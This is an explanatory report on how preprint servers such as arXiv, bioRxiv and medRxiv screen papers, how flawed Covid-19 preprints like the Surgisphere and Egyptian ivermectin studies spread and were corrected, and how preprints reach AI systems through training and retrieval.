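# Preprint servers as a source of knowledge for AI systems, and who should check what they post

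## Preprint servers and their checks before 2020

A preprint server is a website that posts research papers before other specialists have assessed them. AI developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on these papers, and AI tools look them up when a user asks a question. People receive answers based on work nobody has reviewed. Server operators, AI developers, authors, funders and regulators have not settled which of them should check it.

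A preprint is usually a research paper that its authors make public before peer review. *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission* (Bourne, Polka and colleagues, 2017) also counts papers that journals have rejected and papers that have passed review and await publication. Most servers screen papers before posting them. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this screening as a basic check for problems such as plagiarism or offensive content. arXiv, the oldest of the large servers, calls its screening "moderation".

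Peer review is slower and more demanding than screening. Other specialists, usually at a journal's request, assess a paper's methods and claims and advise on whether to publish it. It is also less dependable than outsiders tend to assume. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It also cites studies in which reviewers often missed major errors. Still, a reviewed paper has had at least one or two readers whose task was to find fault with it, which may not be true of a paper that was only screened.

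Withdrawing a preprint marks it as no longer valid but leaves a record of it online, while removing it takes the text down. Retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. The physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, writes in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that an author who withdraws an arXiv paper adds a notice on top, and every earlier version remains open to readers with its original date.

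### Who runs the servers

Malicki, Jeroncic and colleagues counted the records on dozens of servers on 29 May 2020 for *Preprint Servers' Policies, Submission Requirements, and Transparency in Reporting and Research Integrity* (2020). The table gives their counts for seven of the best-known servers and each server's operator at the time. The counts are rough because some servers do not separate preprints from published articles.

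| Server | Main fields | Operator in 2020 | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | Cornell University (non-profit) | 1,708,255 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, some health research | Elsevier (commercial publisher) | 802,602 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (non-profit) | 84,009 |
| OSF Preprints | All fields | Center for Open Science (non-profit) | 17,174 |
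| Preprints.org | All fields | MDPI (commercial publisher, which declared the preprint service non-profit) | 14,052 |
| Research Square | All fields | Research Square (a company that the publisher Springer Nature later bought) | 12,962 |
| medRxiv | Medicine and health | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory with partners (non-profit) | 5,935 |

arXiv left Cornell in 2026 and became an independent non-profit organisation. The Center for Open Science supplies software as well as a server of its own, and separate communities run their own sites on it, such as PsyArXiv for psychology. In biomedicine the non-profits were in the majority but far from alone. Kirkham, Penfold and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic examination of preprint platforms*, found that academic groups, scientific societies or funders owned 28 of the 44 platforms that took biomedical papers, while publishers or other companies owned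 14 wholly or in part. Individuals or small communities owned the other two.

### From a mailing list to a moderated archive

Physicists exchanged preprints on paper long before the web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that in the 1980s the big institutes mailed out their new papers every week, but only to friends, because postage cost money. Sigurðsson, then a graduate student, would wait in a hallway until a professor had finished with the week's batch and thrown it out. By the end of the decade a young physicist, Joanne Cohn, was collecting papers on string theory and related subjects by hand and emailing them to a list that grew past a hundred researchers.

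Emailed papers soon filled the small disk quotas of the time. A physicist's complaint about this at a meeting in Aspen, Colorado, in June 1991 gave Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the idea of a central computer that would store the papers and send out full texts only on request. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, dates the first submission to 14 August 1991. He expected about a hundred papers a year from one subfield of particle physics and planned to delete each after three months. Four hundred arrived in the first half-year, and users persuaded him not to delete any, which later made the archive useful as a store of text for machines.

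Nobody designed a system of checks, because editorial control was "barely necessary", as Ginsparg writes, while most internet users were still academics. Fear of embarrassment kept bad papers out. Authors knew that they could never fully take a paper back and that colleagues would read it the next morning. In the CERN Courier interview, Sigurðsson says that arXiv "ran on reputational risk". For *Automating the Horae* (2016), the sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo asked Ginsparg who belonged to the community that arXiv served. Ginsparg answered that it was the people he and his colleagues knew and respected, and those whom they in turn recommended: "our friends and the friends of our friends".

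This worked well for its purpose, but it relied on authors having a reputation in the field that they wanted to keep. Someone who posts under an invented name, or who will never need physicists to think well of them, has little to lose. As arXiv opened to the web and to new subjects, it added three kinds of check to compensate.

In 1992 the mathematician Dave Morrison proposed an algebraic geometry section for arXiv and became its moderator, which set the pattern for later sections. Moderators are working scientists, nearly all unpaid. arXiv named 135 of them when Reyes-Galindo wrote. By early 2022 it had about 200 for some 150 categories, and Scientific American reported that each might deal with up to 30 papers a day.

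Endorsement followed in January 2004. A person who wanted to post in a subject for the first time now needed an established author in that subject to vouch for them, though arXiv gave most people at recognised universities and laboratories an automatic pass. The endorser had to know the person or see the paper, without having to read it closely or confirm that it was right. (Library Learning Space (2026) reported that arXiv tightened the rule on 21 January 2026, so that an institutional email address no longer suffices for a newcomer.)

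Software took over much of the remaining checking. Ginsparg writes that by 2017, programs compared each day's 500 to 1,000 new papers with the whole archive to find duplicates and any shared run of seven or more words. They also checked for missing references, missing text and mismatched author names.

One of these programs began as a sorting aid. It takes the technical words in a paper, such as "superconductivity" or "black hole", and measures how common each one is in the past papers of every category. It combines those frequencies into a score for each category and proposes the category with the highest score, a method called a naive Bayes classifier. Ginsparg noticed that some papers fitted no category, and that these tended to be the work of cranks. He told Reyes-Galindo he was surprised that a program built to recognise subjects also seemed to detect quality. A companion program ignores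 technical terms and counts only the most common English words. Outsiders' papers stood out here too, because people who train in a field learn its habits of phrasing along with its content.

Both programs measure how closely a new paper resembles papers that arXiv has already accepted, and neither tests whether its results are true. Resemblance was a fair proxy for competence as long as years of training were the only way to acquire the style. Moderators also see the program's scores when they decide, and their decisions then help to update the program, which creates a feedback loop.

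### One paper's way through arXiv

Around 2016, a postdoctoral researcher in condensed-matter physics who had posted on arXiv before would submit a new paper by uploading the source files, choosing a category and granting arXiv a licence to distribute the text. Software then checked the files for technical faults, compared the wording with papers already in the archive, and scored the paper for subject and style. If she worked at a recognised institution, her submission received less scrutiny than one from someone unknown to arXiv.

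A paper that isn't flagged goes online automatically, usually the next day, even if no moderator has approved it. Reyes-Galindo calls this "negative moderation": a paper is posted unless someone stops it. The moderator for the paper's category probably looks at it, but only briefly. The five moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed in 2015 looked for familiar names, a title on a current topic and suitable references. They opened the abstract for a small share of papers and read very few in full.

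If the software had flagged her paper, the moderator could have posted it where she asked, moved it to another specialist category, moved it to "general physics", or rejected it. arXiv told moderators to accept papers when in doubt. One moderator remembered rejecting three to five papers in ten years. arXiv rejected just under 1 percent of physics submissions in the year to June 2015. By early 2022, according to Scientific American, it was holding about 6 percent of all submissions for a closer look and rejecting about 2 percent.

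When the paper goes online, arXiv gives it a permanent number and the suffix v1. If a reader points out a mistake, the author can post a corrected v2. The link without a suffix then leads to the newest version, and v1 stays available. The author can also withdraw the paper. arXiv's moderators seldom step in at this stage. Ginsparg says that they initiate corrections or retractions for under 0.1 percent of submissions, and that readers usually notice the problem first.

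Ginsparg has never claimed much for the procedure. In Scientific American he called it a "one-look approximation to peer review", and in 2017 he wrote that such minimal control was not "remotely sufficient" by itself and that if preprints had come first, scientists would still have had to invent something like journals. By his count, more than 80 percent of the high-energy physics papers posted between 2007 and 2014 later appeared in a journal, and most of the rest were theses, lecture notes or conference papers. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar estimate for computer science, about 77 percent. However, someone reading a new preprint does not know whether a journal will later publish it.

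Most public complaints about arXiv's moderation in these years held that it was too strict. The Nobel laureate Brian Josephson accused it of blacklisting. Physicists regarded the general physics category as a dumping ground, so papers that moderators sent there acquired a stigma, which the site never mentioned. In 2021 moderators rejected a paper by Chao-Yang Lu and Jian-Wei Pan, two leading quantum physicists, without a detailed explanation, as is arXiv's practice. An outside physicist who read it told Scientific American that it was well within scope and that readers should have had the chance to judge it. Anyone proposing stricter checks has to consider cases like this one. A volunteer with thirty papers to get through will sometimes accept a bad paper or reject a good one, and authors learn of a wrongful rejection immediately.

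### Biology and medicine

Biologists took up preprints two decades after physicists. Ginsparg urged a group of them to do so in 1998, and the next year Harold Varmus, then director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), proposed an electronic archive with a preprint section. The archive launched as PubMed Central, without the preprints. The resistance was partly about credit, because biologists recognised only journal publication as proof of who had found something first, and partly about patients. Unlike a false claim about superconductors, which wastes other physicists' time, a false claim about a drug may reach someone who is taking it.

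Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, opened bioRxiv in 2013 on arXiv's model. Akers (2018), in *Report from the Medical Library Association's InSight Initiative Summit 1*, summarises a March 2018 talk by John Inglis, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, on how bioRxiv worked. Staff screened each manuscript for appropriateness and posted it within 24 to 48 hours, with a date stamp and a permanent identifier. Bourne and colleagues call this screening "cursory". They also report that bioRxiv refused papers that could damage human health if posted, a rule that physics had never needed. Their example is unverified claims about the side effects of vaccines.

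By the time of his talk, bioRxiv held 22,000 manuscripts, and Inglis was preparing medRxiv, a stricter sister site for clinical research that opened on 11 June 2019. His talk gave the fullest description of medRxiv's intended screening. Under that plan, a clinical paper would proceed as follows.

Qualified professionals screen submissions to medRxiv against fixed criteria. They first check that a paper is original research, because the server does not accept reviews, opinion pieces or case reports. They then look for the authors' academic or professional affiliations, a statement of conflicts of interest, and evidence that an ethics board approved the study or exempted it. They can also reject a paper for its content. Kirkham and colleagues, who finished collecting their data in January 2020, list medRxiv among the few platforms that checked for unfounded medical claims. If a paper passes,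 medRxiv posts it with a disclaimer for doctors, journalists and the public that it has not been peer-reviewed, and the authors can forward it to a journal.

This is much more checking than a physics paper went through. The criteria in the plan establish that identifiable professionals ran an approved study, and the screen for medical claims stops the plainly dangerous ones. But neither requires anyone to check the team's arithmetic, look at the data, or ask whether sixty patients were enough.

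Some medical editors thought the gap was reason enough to reject the idea entirely. In January 2019 four journals, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, *The Bone & Joint Journal*, *The Journal of Orthopaedic Research* and *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, announced that they would not accept clinical research that had appeared on a preprint server. Their editors argued that first drafts routinely leave out weaknesses that reviewers then make authors disclose, and that on a medical server the first draft is probably all that anyone will see. They had talked at length with one of medRxiv's developers and remained unpersuaded that the benefits outweighed the possible harm to patients. The editors made a strong case for what reviewers add but wrote less about how often unreviewed papers had hurt anyone. With medRxiv not yet open, there was little evidence either way.

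### What the audits of 2020 found

Until 2020 hardly anyone had compared the servers' rules. Then two teams did so within months of each other.

Between late January and the end of March 2020, Mario Malicki read the policy pages of 57 servers, which together held about three million preprints, and went through the submission forms of 56 of them without submitting anything. Malicki found some kind of screening mentioned on 47 servers, of which 39 screened before posting and eight only afterwards. The other ten had no mention of screening.

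Malicki and colleagues also listed 18 topics that bear on honest and complete reporting, from data sharing to plagiarism, and noted which ones each server addressed. The median server addressed one. Fifteen servers addressed plagiarism and two addressed image manipulation. Nine required authors to declare conflicts of interest, and none gave guidance on how to report statistics. The ten servers with more than 500 health preprints addressed a median of five topics, but four of these servers did not require authors to declare ethics approval.

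These figures are based on what servers wrote on their web pages, and the authors acknowledge that a server may check more than it mentions there. One person extracted all the data. Elsevier, which owns SSRN, paid for Malicki's position and employed one of the co-authors.

Kirkham and colleagues came closer to actual practice by filling in a form for each of their 44 biomedical platforms and asking the operators to correct it. Operators of 38 platforms confirmed their entries. Thirty-three platforms gave details of their screening. The most common checks were for scope, plagiarism and legal or ethical problems. Fourteen platforms involved researchers who knew the subject, and only Research Square, bioRxiv and medRxiv looked for unfounded medical claims. Two platforms, Therapoid and viXra, did no screening before posting. Therapoid relied on its readers to screen papers, and viXra, a site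 popular with authors whom arXiv had rejected, acted only when someone raised a problem.

The platforms also differed in how they handled withdrawn papers. Some kept a page recording that the paper had existed, but this was not standard, so a preprint could disappear without a notice. A later audit of 37 servers, *Policies of biomedical preprint servers on conflicts of interest*, found important details still missing from their policies in the summer of 2021, after the pandemic had changed what the medical servers would accept.

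None of this shows how well the screening worked, because both teams in 2020 recorded which checks existed without submitting flawed papers to test them. The safest reading is that just before the pandemic, most servers kept out spam and obvious plagiarism, a handful kept out dangerous medical advice, and nearly all would probably have posted a competent-looking paper with a wrong result.

### How a preprint reaches an AI answer

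Preprints can reach an AI system through training, in which a developer adjusts the numbers inside a language model until it accurately predicts a large body of text, the training corpus. The corpus holds each preprint as it stood on the day it was copied. What the model absorbs is spread across billions of numbers rather than stored as a document it can look up, generally with no record of which paper a claim came from or whether anyone had reviewed that paper. If the authors withdraw a paper a month later, the server can post a notice, but the model stays the same until the developer changes it. Few servers had planned for such use. Only seven of the 57 in the audit by Malicki and colleagues stated that they allowed text mining, meaning the analysis of papers by software. In 2017, Bourne and colleagues had urged authors to choose licences that permit it, hoping that programs would help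 scientists filter a literature too large for human readers.

The other route is retrieval, in which the tool searches the web or a database when a question arrives and gives the model passages that seem relevant to use in its answer. A withdrawal can take effect at once here if the notice is attached to the paper, but the databases in between do not always require that. Europe PMC, a free index of life-science papers, asks the servers it covers to have a screening procedure. However, *Europe PMC in 2023* lists a preprint's title, authors and abstract as "essential" data and its withdrawal or removal status as merely "desired". The US National Library of Medicine was more selective when it began to make preprints findable through PubMed, its widely used medical search engine. *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* describes how the library looked for servers with rigorous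 public policies on plagiarism, competing interests and misconduct and a record of changes to each paper, and began with COVID-19 research that the NIH had supported. Only half of the platforms that Kirkham and colleagues studied supplied a machine-readable link from a preprint to the journal article that followed it.

People who work with preprint servers often call them infrastructure, and the word fits in the sense that many people depend on them but few pay for them or take responsibility for what they post. Alex Kohls, who heads the scientific information service at the physics laboratory CERN, told Scientific American that arXiv was "like the backbone for our field". arXiv charges no fee to submit or to read. It posts papers without any warranty and holds each submitter wholly responsible for the contents, and its moderators promise only to judge whether a paper belongs there. AI developers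 became another group of readers, and arXiv had never promised any reader that someone had checked the results.

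## Medical preprints in the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

medRxiv had been open for seven months when the first preprint on the "Wuhan novel coronavirus" reached bioRxiv, its sister server for biology, on 19 January 2020. It had posted 913 papers in 2019. In 2020 it posted 14,070, according to Ross, Sever and colleagues, in *medRxiv Preprint Submissions, Posts, and Key Metrics, 2019-2021*, an analysis by the server's own founders and staff. Earlier epidemics had given the servers little practice. Scientists posted 78 preprints about Zika on bioRxiv during the epidemic of 2015 and 2016, and ten about Ebola during the West African one. By the end of October 2020 they had posted 10,232 about Covid-19 on the two servers.

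In *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) counted 30,260 Covid preprints on the servers they tracked during the pandemic's first ten months, about a quarter of the scientific literature on the disease. medRxiv held 7,882 of them, SSRN 4,180, Research Square 4,089, arXiv 2,592 and bioRxiv 2,328. On bioRxiv and medRxiv, 85 percent of corresponding authors on Covid papers were posting a preprint for the first time, against 69 percent of those writing on other subjects. arXiv began among physicists who knew one another and were careful because they feared embarrassment, a restraint that is weaker among strangers writing in a hurry.

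Few people did the screening. Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, recalls in *The Story behind the Science* (2026) that the team logged papers all day, seven days a week, and that Theodora Bloom, another medRxiv co-founder, asked on a call what would happen "when we all get sick". The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, paid for more staff, and former journal editors helped as freelancers. Screening still took only roughly one to three days, Fraser and colleagues estimate. medRxiv took about two days longer than bioRxiv, but its screening of Covid papers took only about four hours longer than its screening of other papers.

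By the end of 2021, medRxiv had received 33,342 submissions and posted 83 percent of them. Ross and colleagues do not break down the other 17 percent by reason. Many were probably reviews, commentaries and case reports, which medRxiv had never accepted, so the figure does not show how many papers the screeners judged dangerous.

### New rules for Covid papers

medRxiv's screeners had a category for research that they thought a server should not post, "better after peer review", which they shortened to BAPR. Six of the founders explained the reasoning in The BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021). They declined such papers because of the harm that a mistaken conclusion could do, and took no position on whether the conclusions were in fact mistaken. They had in mind the loss of public trust in the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The paper that caused it, by Andrew Wakefield, had appeared in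 a peer-reviewed journal, The Lancet, in 1998.

A screener can apply this test in two days, a great advantage over peer review, because they don't need to reanalyse the data to see that a claim about vaccine deaths would frighten people if it were false. However, the test also flags true claims.

Computer predictions of Covid treatments led to the first new rule. A typical paper used software to estimate how tightly known chemicals would bind to one of the virus's proteins, and proposed those with the best scores as drugs. The servers received many such papers, with strong claims for over-the-counter medicines, herbal remedies and occasionally dangerous chemicals. Staff could not check the computations in depth, and they worried about runs on drugs that other patients needed. Around mid-February 2020, bioRxiv stopped accepting Covid treatment papers based on computation alone, according to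 Chtena, Alperin and colleagues (2025) in *Preprint servers and journals*. The founders later said that both servers required Covid treatment predictions to be accompanied by experiments in the laboratory or in living organisms. The servers still accepted computational work on other subjects.

When vaccination began, medRxiv also tended to send papers on the vaccines' side effects to journals. The founders admitted that critics could call this a departure from their mission to speed up research, and asked readers whether it was the right decision. They did relax their rule against posting work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which they had previously declined because someone could misuse it. Laboratories everywhere were now studying a virus that had already caused a pandemic, so the founders decided that findings about new variants had to circulate quickly. They still screened Covid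 papers for the risk of misuse, and outside experts advised on doubtful cases.

By mid-March 2020 both sites also carried a banner saying that the papers were preliminary and unreviewed, and should not be treated as conclusive, used to guide clinical practice or health behaviour, or reported in the news as established fact.

These policies did not apply to other servers. arXiv continued to post treatment predictions based on computer models, including some that bioRxiv had turned down, though it hired a postdoctoral researcher to help screen Covid papers. ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry, examined treatment claims more closely but did not ban those based on computer models. Some servers added warnings like medRxiv's, and others avoided anything that might look like an editorial judgement. An author could therefore submit a rejected paper to another server.

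### Complaints about refusals

Sever writes that some people called the servers' founders irresponsible for posting any Covid preprints, and others called them censors for declining any. An eminent biologist called them "wimps" for refusing the treatment predictions. A British doctor told them they had blood on their hands for not posting his endorsement of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to Covid patients.

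The most detailed complaint came from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *A comprehensive analysis of articles submitted to preprint servers from one laboratory*, Haslam and Prasad (2023) listed 16 of the laboratory's papers. Servers had refused or removed six, all on Covid-19. SSRN used the same sentence four times to explain that it was "selective" because of the need for caution about medical content. medRxiv refused a paper on statistical errors made by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saying that it was not a systematic evaluation. SSRN then posted that paper, and readers downloaded it 7,959 times. medRxiv posted a paper that SSRN had removed.

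Sixteen papers from one laboratory, counted by their own authors, are weak evidence of how often servers refuse sound work. Two of the six refusals were for earlier versions of the complaint, and most of the six date from 2023, after the worst of the pandemic. But the disagreement between SSRN and medRxiv is hard to explain if either was applying a clear standard. The complaint also identifies a weakness in any rule that protects official health advice, because that advice may itself rest on thin evidence.

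Interviews that Chtena's team conducted for *Does it feel like a scientific paper?* (2024) help to explain the inconsistency. The 14 interviewees, who worked for 13 servers, insisted that their moderation was not peer review, but they often applied similar criteria to tell scientific papers from unscientific ones. They also relied on signs of trustworthiness, such as an author's institution or the usual format of an article. arXiv's moderators had done much the same when they looked for familiar names and suitable references. These shortcuts save time, but they favour authors who already know how a paper should look, and they let careful frauds through.

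### The HIV paper, January 2020

On 31 January 2020, a team of Indian researchers posted a paper on bioRxiv about an "uncanny similarity" between the new virus and HIV. They had found four short stretches in the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, that resembled pieces of HIV proteins. They called the likeness "unlikely to be fortuitous in nature" (quoted in Undark's *In the Race to Crack Covid-19, Scientists Bypass Peer Review*, 2020). People who believed the virus was engineered took the paper as proof.

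Other scientists saw the flaw almost at once. The stretches were so short that similar ones occur by chance in many unrelated organisms, which a biologist could confirm with a quick database search. Critics pointed this out on Twitter and on bioRxiv, where the paper drew 129 comments, and the authors withdrew it after two days.

This was very quick by the standards of scientific publishing, but the paper still became the fourth most tweeted Covid preprint on bioRxiv and medRxiv in Fraser and colleagues' ten-month survey, with 16,608 tweets and 102 news articles. The original text stayed online. Coda Story, a news site, reported that Luc Montagnier, a Nobel laureate in medicine, went on citing it to support a theory that Chinese scientists had made the virus while developing an HIV vaccine.

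### Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020

Didier Raoult's group in Marseille reported in March 2020 that hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus from patients' noses. The researchers analyzed 36 patients, whom they had not randomly assigned to treatment. They left out six others who had started on the drug. Three of those six had gone into intensive care and one had died. Scientists pointed this out online within days.

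Critics later blamed medRxiv for helping to start the rush on the drug by posting the study. Sever and his co-founder John Inglis answered in *In Defense of Preprints* that Raoult had already announced the findings on YouTube and on his institute's website. The peer-reviewed International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents also published the paper on 20 March, the day it appeared on medRxiv. Donald Trump, then US president, promoted the drug as well. If medRxiv had refused the paper, the public would still have heard the claim at about the same time. The journal retracted its version in December 2024, more than four and a half years later.

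Preprints also spread the evidence against hydroxychloroquine. On 30 March 2020, medRxiv posted a trial from Wuhan with encouraging results. Three weeks later it posted a study of US veterans in which patients on the drug did no better than those not taking it. News outlets published 411 articles on the veterans study, about four times as many as on the Wuhan trial. On 15 July medRxiv posted the results of RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, which found that the drug did not reduce deaths. If a server had banned hydroxychloroquine papers in March, it would have had to make an exception to post the veterans study in April.

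### Surgisphere, April to June 2020

Surgisphere was a small American company that said it had collected patient records from hundreds of hospitals worldwide. In April 2020 its founder, Sapan Desai, and several co-authors posted a paper on SSRN reporting that patients given ivermectin, a drug against parasites, died of Covid-19 far less often. Advocates of the drug in Latin America cited the paper. Two papers in leading medical journals then used the company's data. One, published in The Lancet on 22 May, covered 96,032 patients and linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Within days, the World Health Organization suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial.

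Outside researchers and reporters exposed the problem. James Watson, a statistician who worked on a hydroxychloroquine trial, organised an open letter that listed implausible features of the data and drew more than a hundred signatures. Journalists at The Guardian found that the paper reported more Covid deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by then. When Surgisphere refused to give auditors the full dataset, the co-authors asked for a retraction, and The Lancet retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publishing it. The New England Journal of Medicine retracted the other paper the same day, about five weeks after publication.

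The ivermectin paper was gone from SSRN by mid-June. *An evaluation of the preprints produced at the beginning* of the 2022 mpox emergency observes that this kind of removal has a drawback of its own. A journal keeps a retracted article online with a notice, but someone who relied on a removed preprint can no longer look up what it claimed.

### The Egyptian ivermectin trial, November 2020 to July 2021

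In November 2020 Research Square posted a paper on a trial by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University and colleagues. The paper reported that ivermectin cut Covid deaths by about 90 percent, a larger effect than that of any proven treatment. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, later noticed that its introduction contained copied text and obtained the file of patient data. Some of the recorded deaths had occurred before the trial began, and other researchers found groups of patients whose records looked like duplicates. Research Square withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, eight months after posting it.

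By then, Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and colleagues had included Elgazzar's data in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials into one estimate and gives more weight to trials with more patients and more events. Most ivermectin trials were small and recorded few deaths, so a fairly large trial with a huge effect could change the average substantially. The pooled analysis found 56 percent fewer deaths among patients who took the drug. When Hill's team repeated it without the suspect and poor-quality trials, the survival benefit disappeared.

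How long each paper lasted depended mainly on what readers could see. The flaw in the HIV paper was visible in the text, and the paper lasted two days. The Lancet paper lasted 13 days, and readers could compare it with death counts from public records. The Egyptian trial's summary figures looked tidy, and its fabricated or corrupted records were found only when someone opened the data. medRxiv asked authors to declare whether their data were available, but its staff had no time to inspect data files. Research Square's screening did not cover them either.

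### Whether journals did better

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of the medical journal JAMA, writes in *Forty years of changes in scientific publishing* (2026) that preprint servers posted early reports of success with drugs, including ivermectin, that later proved ineffective. He adds that a pandemic is not representative of how the servers usually work. Sever, writing a few months earlier about critics of preprints in general, argues that the problematic work was often in journals, and that every preprint on his servers at least carried a notice that nobody had reviewed it.

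The hydroxychloroquine and Surgisphere cases support Sever's view. In both, a journal gave a bad study the authority of peer review, and in the Surgisphere case the journal papers did more damage than the preprint. The Egyptian trial is harder to reconcile with his view, because it influenced doctors for eight months even though no journal had published it.

Early numbers support the servers less clearly than Sever does. *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a tally of 33 withdrawn or retracted Covid papers, 13 of them preprints and 20 journal articles. Preprints made up 39 percent of the tally but about a quarter of the Covid literature at the time. The tally is poor evidence for either side, because with only 33 cases the difference may be chance, and an author can withdraw a preprint far more easily than a journal can retract an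 article.

The servers' defenders also credit preprints with saving lives. Sever has no doubt that the early release of RECOVERY's preprint on dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduced deaths among the sickest patients, did so. The preprint went up on medRxiv on 22 June 2020, six days after the investigators announced the result in a press release, and British hospitals had already begun to act on the announcement. The preprint let doctors elsewhere examine the numbers before changing their practice, which is a real benefit but a more modest one than Sever claims.

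### How much papers changed on publication

If peer review repairs serious faults, preprints should differ from their journal versions. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared 184 papers from bioRxiv and medRxiv with their journal versions, all published by 30 April 2020. Software marked every difference between the two abstracts, and four people rated how each difference affected the conclusions. In *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, Oikonomidi and colleagues (2020) examined studies of treatments and prevention that existed in more than one version. They counted a change in results as important if the effect changed by at least a tenth or crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

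Later work focused on randomised trials, the strongest design for testing a treatment. *Consistency of covid-19 trial preprints with published reports* (Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials up to August 2021. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 trial preprints posted in 2021 and found that journals had published 119 of them.

| Study | Compared | Changes found |
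|---|---|---|
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 Covid studies with several versions | Important change in results in 21%; change in the abstract's conclusion in 24% |
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 preprints and their articles | Major change to a main conclusion in 17.2% of Covid abstracts and 7.2% of others |
| Zeraatkar and colleagues | 74 Covid trials | No important disagreement |
| *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* | 119 Covid trials | Some difference in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 55%; main conclusion changed in 2 trials |

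The first two studies covered the pandemic's opening months and included weaker kinds of research, which probably explains much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Even in those months, only one of the 184 abstracts contradicted its earlier version. For trials, *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (2024) also found mostly trivial differences, though one trial's effect changed direction.

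These results offer only limited reassurance because they cover only preprints that journals went on to publish. When Brierley and colleagues collected their data, journals had published 4 percent of Covid preprints. By the end of 2021, journals had published 47 percent of what medRxiv had posted in 2020, so more than half of that year's papers had no reviewed version to compare. Such comparisons also leave out the Egyptian trial.

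The studies also measure how much papers change, which is only a rough guide to whether they were right. A paper may stay the same because it was right or because reviewers missed its errors. Surgisphere's data, for example, got past reviewers at two leading journals. Zeraatkar and colleagues conclude that people who use evidence should consider preprints, since for months preprints are the only source of results for many trials. This seems right as a rule for ordinary trials. They also warn that including preprints can alter the results of a meta-analysis, and the ivermectin case shows that the results can be badly distorted when nobody asks for the underlying data.

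The gap between preprints and published articles may have narrowed since. A recent study used a language model to compare 72,644 pairs of preprint and article abstracts and found that the share with substantial revisions fell from 17 percent to 5.7 percent over the years it covered. A scientist who reviewed the study in 2026 on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, suspected the method understated the changes. The model apparently read both abstracts together before picking out the main claim, so it might have favoured claims that appeared in both.

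### What readers saw

People outside science had rarely read preprints before 2020. Fraser and colleagues found that 28.7 percent of Covid preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv appeared in at least one news article, compared with 1.0 percent of the servers' other preprints from the same months. Preprints were also cited in 52 of 81 policy documents on Covid-19 from the World Health Organization, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the UK Parliament's science office, though they usually made up less than a fifth of the references.

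The public and specialists mostly read different papers. Only one of the preprints in the top ten for tweets, news or blogs was also among the ten that scientists cited most. Hashtags used with the most popular papers included those of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement. Ross and colleagues counted 312 medRxiv preprints with very high online attention scores up to the end of 2021, and all but one concerned Covid-19.

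The warning banner did not reliably reach these readers. Alice Fleerackers, a communication researcher, and colleagues analysed news stories from the early months of the pandemic that mentioned Covid preprints. Only about half of the stories gave any sign that the science was uncertain, such as calling the study unreviewed or preliminary, and outlets more often called the work simply "research". medRxiv could put a notice on its own pages but could not control how reporters described the preprints. The researchers did not test whether readers who saw such a notice believed the claim any less.

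### Checking papers after posting

Supporters of preprints had long argued that open criticism would make up for light screening, and it often did for the most widely read papers. The most tweeted Covid preprint on the two servers, a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, drew 582 comments. Statisticians objected that false positives from the test could account for much of the result, and within two weeks the authors posted a revised version with wider margins of error.

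Most papers received no such attention. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* found that only 7.3 percent of 52,736 preprints from 2020 had any comments. In the sample it examined, the typical preprint with comments had one, and the median comment was 43 words long. Some of the others may have been criticized on Twitter, but nothing linked that criticism to the paper, so a later reader would have had to search for it.

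Organised review was better but much scarcer. The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium sorted and appraised new papers for doctors and health officials. By 1 January 2021, its expert teams had posted reviews of 132 preprints, roughly one in a hundred of the about 13,000 that had passed through its system in nine months. *Curating and translating the evidence about SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19* reports that when a journal later published one of the reviewed preprints, the team's review had typically come out 43 days earlier.

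Withdrawal was rarer still. By the end of 2021, medRxiv had withdrawn 47 of its 27,674 preprints, 30 of them about Covid-19. It had withdrawn 0.18 percent of Covid papers and 0.15 percent of the rest. These rates are oddly close, given that people wrote the Covid papers much faster and many more of their conclusions changed in journals. Probably withdrawals depend more on scandal than on error, and most wrong preprints stay up.

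The screening rules have had even less scrutiny than the papers. A group of readers that included Bloom and a former director of Preprints.org reviewed *Does it feel like a scientific paper?* and asked for research into which moderation practices are most effective. One of them also wanted to know where rejected preprints end up. By the end of 2021, medRxiv had received 5,668 submissions that it did not post. Some would surely have done harm and some were only commentaries, but without a follow-up of those papers, nobody can say how much harm the rules prevented or how much sound research they held back.

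## Preprints as training text for language models, 2020 to 2026

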